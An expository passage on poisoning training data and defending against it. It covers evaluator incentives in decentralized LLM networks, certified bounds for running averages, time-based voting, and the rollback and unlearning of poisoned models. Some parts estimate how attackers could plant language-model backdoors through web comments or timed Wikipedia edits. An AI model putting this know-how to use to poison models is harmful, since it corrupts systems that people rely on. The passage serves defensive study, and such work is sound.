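If no validation set exists, other participants can judge quality, but they need a reason to judge honestly. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a network in which independent computers run language models for a fee. For each answer, the network selects a few evaluators to score it from 0 to 10 and combines their scores into a consensus, which determines the answering computer's reward. The network pays each evaluator more the closer its score is to the consensus, and deducts an allowance for computing cost.

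The simulated lying evaluators added noise, raised scores, lowered scores, or occasionally made large changes. Before any attack, the median of the five evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.75 with answer quality, compared with 0.58 for the mean. When four of the five lied, the median still reduced the small effects of noise and occasional large changes, but it did worse than the mean when the liars consistently lowered or raised their scores. Lowering scores cut rewards for answers by 52% with the mean and 57% with the median, while raising scores increased rewards by 39% with the mean and 45% with the median. The network selected three evaluators per answer, so at least two were always liars. Liars who shift their scores by the same amount also stay close to the consensus, so the payment rule penalises the honest evaluator instead.

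Trust weights based on past agreement made almost no difference. An evaluator gained trust whenever its score was within five points of the consensus, so most weights tended to rise towards the maximum. The consensus also depended on the same evaluators whose trust it was used to set.

Even an evaluator that was not designed to lie could be paid for bad work. One program's scores had a correlation of −0.49 with answer quality, so it tended to score worse answers higher, yet it still received a positive reward. The simulation was also easier than a real network, because every evaluator compared the answer with a known correct one.

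When penalties depend on other participants, people can use them to harm each other, as happened with false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. But in their simulated fishery, even the models trained on harmful data mostly filed accurate reports. Overfishing by others reduced their own catch, so accurate reporting served their interests even without payment.

### Who responds to the payments

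The table compares the effects of each mechanism on the three kinds of contributor.

| Mechanism | Careless | Selfish | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit with an independent check | Pay for detected errors | Deterred if the deposit is large enough | Deterred only if qD exceeds the outside gain |
| Original peer prediction | Usually earn less | May agree on a fixed answer | Not deterred by small payments |
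| Peer truth serum | Usually earn less | Gain nothing by guessing, but may collude | Not deterred by small payments |
| Correlated agreement | Usually earn less | Earn nothing from a fixed answer | Tolerated as a minority |
| Buying datasets | Earn less if their data mislead | Can sell invented data | Paid even for fake data |
| Refunds decided by the model | Lose deposits while the model is accurate | May submit only what the model already accepts | Lose deposits unless they corrupt the model |
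| Bayesian federated mechanism | Often paid, because the threshold is loose | Can return the model unchanged | Blocked if the clean validation set exposes the poison |
| Paying evaluators for agreement | Can still earn money | Rewarded for following the consensus | Can control the consensus as a majority |

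## Limiting the damage of poison that is not detected

Payments and penalties do little to deter a hostile contributor who can gain more from outside the system. An operator can also accept that some poison will get in and limit its harm without deciding which items are poisoned.

### How far a running average can move

Suppose the traffic server processes reports one at a time and updates its estimate of the speed, θ, with each new report *z*:

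θ ← (1 − η)θ + η*z*.

The constant η is the weight of the newest report. Honest reports average 50 km/h, and an attacker who sends a share ε of the reports always reports the same speed, *a*. The average incoming report is then 50 + ε(*a* − 50), and the estimate settles around that value, whatever η is. The attacker therefore shifts the estimate's long-run average as far as it would shift a plain mean, which is 2.5 km/h if fifty phones report 0.

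What η controls is how far one report can move the estimate and how quickly an attack takes effect.

| η | Fall after one report of 0 | Reports until half of the 2.5 km/h shift appears | Standard deviation of the estimate, honest data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 km/h | 7 | 2.3 km/h |
| 0.001 | 0.05 km/h | 693 | 0.22 km/h |
| 0.00001 | 0.0005 km/h | 69,315 | 0.02 km/h |

At 1,000 reports a minute, the smallest η in the table would limit the shift from a ten-minute attack to 0.24 km/h. But it would also make the map slow to show a real jam. If honestly reported speeds fell from 50 km/h to 20 km/h, the estimate would fall by only 2.9 km/h in the first ten minutes.

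Watching the map doesn't help the attacker increase the average shift, because that shift depends only on the average of the false reports. If the server rejects speeds below 0, the average of the false reports can't be below 0. The operator can therefore guarantee that no attacker with 5% of the reports, adaptive or not, will lower the long-run average by more than 2.5 km/h. Such a guarantee is called a certificate, a proved upper bound on the harm that any attacker of a stated strength can do.

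### A certificate for adaptive attackers

The worst attack is rarely so obvious. Bose and colleagues therefore model the adaptive attacker's problem as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions with uncertain results:

- The state is the learner's current parameters, θ.
- The action is the next poisoned item, which the attacker picks from the permitted set after seeing θ.
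- The learner then receives the poisoned item with probability ε, or an honest one otherwise, and updates θ.
- The attacker's reward is the harm ℓ(θ), such as the learner's error.

The attacker wants the highest average reward over an endless run. Finding the best strategy directly is usually intractable, so Bose and colleagues prove an upper bound instead. For any function λ(θ), the average harm can't exceed the largest value, over all parameters and permitted items, of

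ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ),

where θ′ is the result of the next update and E is the expected value. The proof uses the fact that the distribution of θ eventually stops changing. From then on, λ(θ′) and λ(θ) have the same average, so they cancel and only the average harm remains. An average can't exceed the largest possible value.

Every λ gives a valid bound, but most of these bounds are useless. In the road example, let the harm be 50 − θ, the amount by which the map understates the speed. With λ = 0, the bound is 50 km/h, which the operator already knew because the estimate can't fall below 0. A better choice is λ(θ) = (50 − θ)/η, the total harm the present error will do before it fades. The terms in θ then cancel, leaving ε(50 − *z*). This is largest when *z* is 0, so the bound is 2.5 km/h, and an attacker who always reports 0 reaches it.

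Bose and colleagues have a computer search for the best λ among quadratic functions. They show that this is practical for running averages and for linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of their inputs. They then choose the learner's settings to minimise

(error without an attack) + κ × (certificate),

averaged over a family of plausible honest distributions. The constant κ expresses how much the operator cares about security. For classifiers, the settings are the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, which here means shrinking the weights slightly at every update. For running averages, the setting is the amount of random noise that the learner adds to each update.

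Regularisation limits the attacker but makes the estimate less accurate. In a running average, a regularisation strength of σ divides the long-run estimate by 1 + σ. With σ at 0.1, the fifty phones can lower the estimate by 2.3 km/h instead of 2.5, but the estimate is 4.5 km/h too low even without an attack. Pulling the estimate towards the road's usual speed instead of zero would avoid this error on ordinary days, but it would also understate the slowdown in every real jam.

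The researchers tested classifiers on pairs of classes from three image collections. For handwritten digits, they chose the settings using four pairs, such as 4 and 9, then trained a classifier to tell 1 from 7 while an attacker controlled 1% to 5% of the stream. They tried false labels and two attacks that calculate a harmful item from the model's current parameters. The loss under attack always stayed below the certificate. The true worst case lies between the strongest attack they tried and the certificate, so a wide gap may mean either that the certificate is loose or that the attacks were weak. They also trained a simple model to predict how people rate chatbot answers for helpfulness and correctness. Both the certificates and the attacks showed that badly chosen settings left this model vulnerable.

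In the experiment with running averages, Bose and colleagues tuned the added noise on ten random distributions of 20-dimensional data and tested it on fifty others. They report much smaller errors than without noise. But noise that averages zero can't reduce the attacker's average shift, and it adds scatter, so the worst-case squared error should rise. In their published objective, too, the noise appears only in terms that grow with it, so the minimum is at zero noise. The experiment must therefore differ from the formulas in some way.

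*Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a summary by ServiceNow, where one of the researchers works, suggests uses from fraud detection to the reward models that help train chatbots. So far, the method covers only the linear part of such systems. In the image tests, a pretrained network first reduced each picture to 30 numbers, and the certificate assumes that nobody had poisoned that network.

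The method also needs the family of plausible honest distributions, which takes the place of a clean reference set. A traffic operator could build one from the speeds on many similar roads. This is easier than finding clean data for one road this morning, but fifty phones that report false speeds on all of those roads would distort the family too. The certificate also assumes no drift and limits only the long-run average harm, so the harm could still be severe for ten minutes.

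### Measuring an attack in months

These limits depend on ε, which an attacker can often raise with little effort by sending more items. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how hard it is to reach a language model's training data through comments on web pages. About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments, 72% of the comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds. To place the 250 documents that can plant a simple backdoor, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with software that posts automatically.

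In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) measure an attack by its earliness and duration. Earliness is the time from the first poisoned item to the end of data collection, and duration is the time from the first poisoned item to the last. If an attacker is active in March and April and collection ends in December, the earliness is ten months and the duration is two, counting the first and last months. Within those two months, the attacker may insert or remove any number of items.

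Their defence, temporal aggregation, relies on voting. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), voting among models trained on different parts of the data is the most popular route to provable protection. Wang and Feizi divide the data by date:

1. At the end of each month, train a new classifier on the last *n* months of data.
2. Keep the latest *k* classifiers.
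3. Let them vote on each new item, and give the answer with the most votes.

Suppose *n* is 1 and *k* is 24, and a headline gets 21 votes for "politics" and three for "world news". An attack that began in the last eight months can have affected only eight classifiers. Even if all eight switched from "politics" to "world news", "politics" would still win by 13 to 11. Even a unanimous vote can't protect against attacks that began more than a year ago, because they could have changed more than half of the votes.

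An attack that lasts τ months affects up to τ + *n* − 1 classifiers, because each month of data contributes to *n* of them. If *n* were 12, a single poisoned month would affect half of the 24 voting classifiers, so a small *n* is much safer.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, in 41 categories. A single classifier trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. Using 24 monthly classifiers lowered accuracy only slightly. The guarantee then covered a sizeable share of the headlines against attacks that started as much as 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. The limits for duration are lower because an attack of a given length may fall anywhere in the two years, including the months whose classifiers voted correctly.

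The calculation needs no clean data. An operator can count the votes of classifiers that may already be poisoned and work out how long an attack must have lasted to have changed the answer. If it must have lasted at least six months, then no shorter attack changed the answer, though the answer may still be wrong. But all the classifiers in the experiment used the same pretrained language model to convert headlines into numbers, and poison in that model would affect every vote.

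The guarantee also applies to honest changes, so if eight months of arbitrary data can't change an answer, eight months of real news can't either. Similarly, a traffic map that followed the majority of the past 24 hours would miss nearly every jam. Most of HuffPost's categories were active in only some of the months, and classifiers trained before a category existed can't vote for it. The effect of older data varied widely by subject. Training a single classifier on the last twelve months instead of the last one lowered accuracy from 59% to 26% for world news but raised it from 42% to 57% for stories about college.

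The method fails against patient attackers, as do the small models that Cretu and colleagues trained on slices of network traffic. Wang and Feizi argue that time is closely tied to the difficulty of an attack. This is plausible where a long attack risks discovery, but a program that posts comments can run for a year almost as easily as for a week.

### Trusting the date

Temporal aggregation requires that attackers can't give a poisoned item a date from before the attack began, though they may delay an honest item by blocking it and uploading it again later. A server that records when each item first arrives satisfies this condition, as long as nobody can tamper with the record.

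Dates on the web are less reliable because the content at an address can change. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) checked a list of 3.3 million images that other researchers had downloaded in 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million of the addresses still returned an image, but only 1.1 million returned exactly the same file. An attacker who takes over an old address can therefore replace its content with poisoned data that still carries the original date.

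The remedy is to store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, and to discard files that no longer match. This would also discard many harmless images, because most of the 1.8 million altered images probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. An operator who keeps the original files doesn't have this problem.

### What continual learning can withstand

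Voting keeps old models separate, whereas a continual learner updates a single model with each new task. Regularisation limits how far each task can move that model. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* works out when this is enough for the model's error to approach zero as the number of tasks, T, grows. It calls attacks "frequent" if they poison a constant share of the tasks and "infrequent" if they poison a fixed number regardless of T. An attack is "unbounded" if the permitted mean square of each change the attacker makes grows at least in proportion to T.

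| How often | Size of each change | Effect on the data | Can the error approach zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded or unbounded | Shifts the average | No guarantee possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Adds only scatter | No guarantee possible |
| Frequent | Bounded | Adds only scatter | Yes |
| Infrequent | Bounded or unbounded | Either | Yes, with a check that rejects suspicious tasks |

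The proof of the two negative results uses the running average from the start of this section, except that the learner may choose a different weight η for each task. If the weights are too small for the influence of the starting point to fade completely, the initial error remains even without an attacker. Weights large enough to remove that error also let the attacker's shift into the average. For simplicity, the attacker in the proof poisons every task. In the road example, where the attacker has a share ε of the reports, no choice of η removes the 2.5 km/h.

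Scatter behaves differently because it averages out. The weights of the T tasks sum to nearly 1, so their squares sum to at least about 1/T. Independent noise with variance M in every task therefore adds at least about M/T to the squared error. This added error can vanish as T grows if M stays fixed, but not if M grows in proportion to T.

If a model suddenly moves a long way, either the new task is poisoned or a clean task is correcting a distortion left by earlier poison. To distinguish these cases, the proposed check for infrequent attacks computes a score from the last two updates that cancels the influence of all earlier tasks. If the score far exceeds its recent average, the system discards both tasks and returns to the model it had before them. With K poisoned tasks out of T, the remaining error is at most proportional to K²/T, so twice as many poisoned tasks require four times as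 many tasks in total to keep the same error bound.

In the experiments, the attacker poisoned 10 of 100 tasks made from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The check detected every attack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the check stayed close to that of an unattacked model. Without the check, the model learned more slowly, but its accuracy curve showed little sign that anything was wrong. The learner can lose up to twenty tasks to ten isolated attacks, because the system discards a neighbouring task along with each poisoned one.

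The theoretical guarantee assumes that all the tasks share one true answer, so it doesn't cover drift. In practice, a lasting change should trigger only one alarm, because once the two latest tasks both come from after the change, they resemble each other and the score returns to normal. This is useful when the change is real, but the method would also come to accept a lasting attack.

Another option is to keep some old examples, but how well this worked also depended on the attack. iCaRL, a method that trains on a mixture of new and stored examples, withstood the infrequent shifts better than EWC, which relies on regularisation. iCaRL did much worse against frequent noise designed to exploit the model's most sensitive features.

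### Holding data back

An operator can also wait before using new data. The delay helps only if other evidence arrives in the meantime, such as a bank's confirmation of fraud or a user's complaint.

Wikipedia publishes periodic copies of its articles, which many developers use to train language models. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* shows that an attacker can predict, usually to within about 30 minutes, when the copying program will reach a given article. A false edit made just before then enters the copy even if a volunteer removes it an hour later. The researchers estimate from records of past edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia had no other defences. Their estimates for the other languages they studied ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

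One proposal is for Wikipedia to hold each copy for a while before releasing it, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Corrections from other editors should not count, since an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good content. Extending the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the copy. These percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reversed. Poison that looks reasonable to human readers would stay in the copy after any delay, and attackers could choose articles that few people watch.

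A day's delay does little harm to an encyclopedia but a lot to a traffic map. Suppose that holding reports for ten minutes let the operator remove 90% of the false ones, reducing the attacker's shift from 2.5 km/h to about 0.25. If rush hour is slowing traffic by 1 km/h every minute, the delay itself causes an error of 10 km/h. Holding the reports is worthwhile only if the true speed changes by less than about 0.2 km/h a minute. Cursor's Tab model is updated in cycles of at most two hours, so a one-day hold would put its training data at least twelve versions behind.

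Delaying an attack can give slower defences time to work. Wang and Feizi point out that if an attack needs months to succeed, detectors have more data to work with before it does.

### Rolling a model back

Delay can't help once the poison is in the model. A running average recovers by itself after an attack stops, and with η at 0.001, half of the shift disappears after 693 honest reports. Neural networks can retain a backdoor much longer, so the operator may need to restore an earlier version and skip the poisoned task. Pawlak and colleagues do this when their detector flags a task.

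If the detector responds at once, the operator loses little by skipping one task. If investigators discover an attack six months later, the operator has to restore the model from before the attack and either lose everything it has learned since or retrain it on the same stream without the poison. Retraining requires stored data and a fairly complete list of what to remove. *Potion* (2024) shows that if the operator removes only the poison it has identified and retrains from scratch, the remaining poison still harms the model. For example, if an attacker planted 600 documents and investigators found 300, the other 300 would still exceed the 250 that were enough for a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

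*Potion* proposes altering the trained model directly, a technique known as machine unlearning. Its method weakens the parameters that matter most for the identified poison until the model no longer reproduces the attacker's labels on those examples. It then continues slightly past that point, in the hope of also removing the effect of poison that was not detected. An earlier version of the technique removed much of the poison's effect but badly damaged the model's ordinary performance.

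Unlearning is unreliable even when the operator knows every poisoned item. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on a network trained on CIFAR-10 with false labels or a backdoor. The methods' success varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting. One method, PGU, preserved the model's accuracy when it had to remove 2,500 false labels, but not when it had to remove 5,000.

In federated learning, the server can also recover from an attack if it has kept records of training. *PDLRecover* (2025) describes methods in which the server stores the shared model and every participant's update from each round. After an attack, the server uses these records to estimate the updates participants would have sent in a clean run, and rebuilds the model without asking them to train again. Storing every update takes a lot of memory, so a later version keeps only selected records and chooses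 how far to roll back the model.
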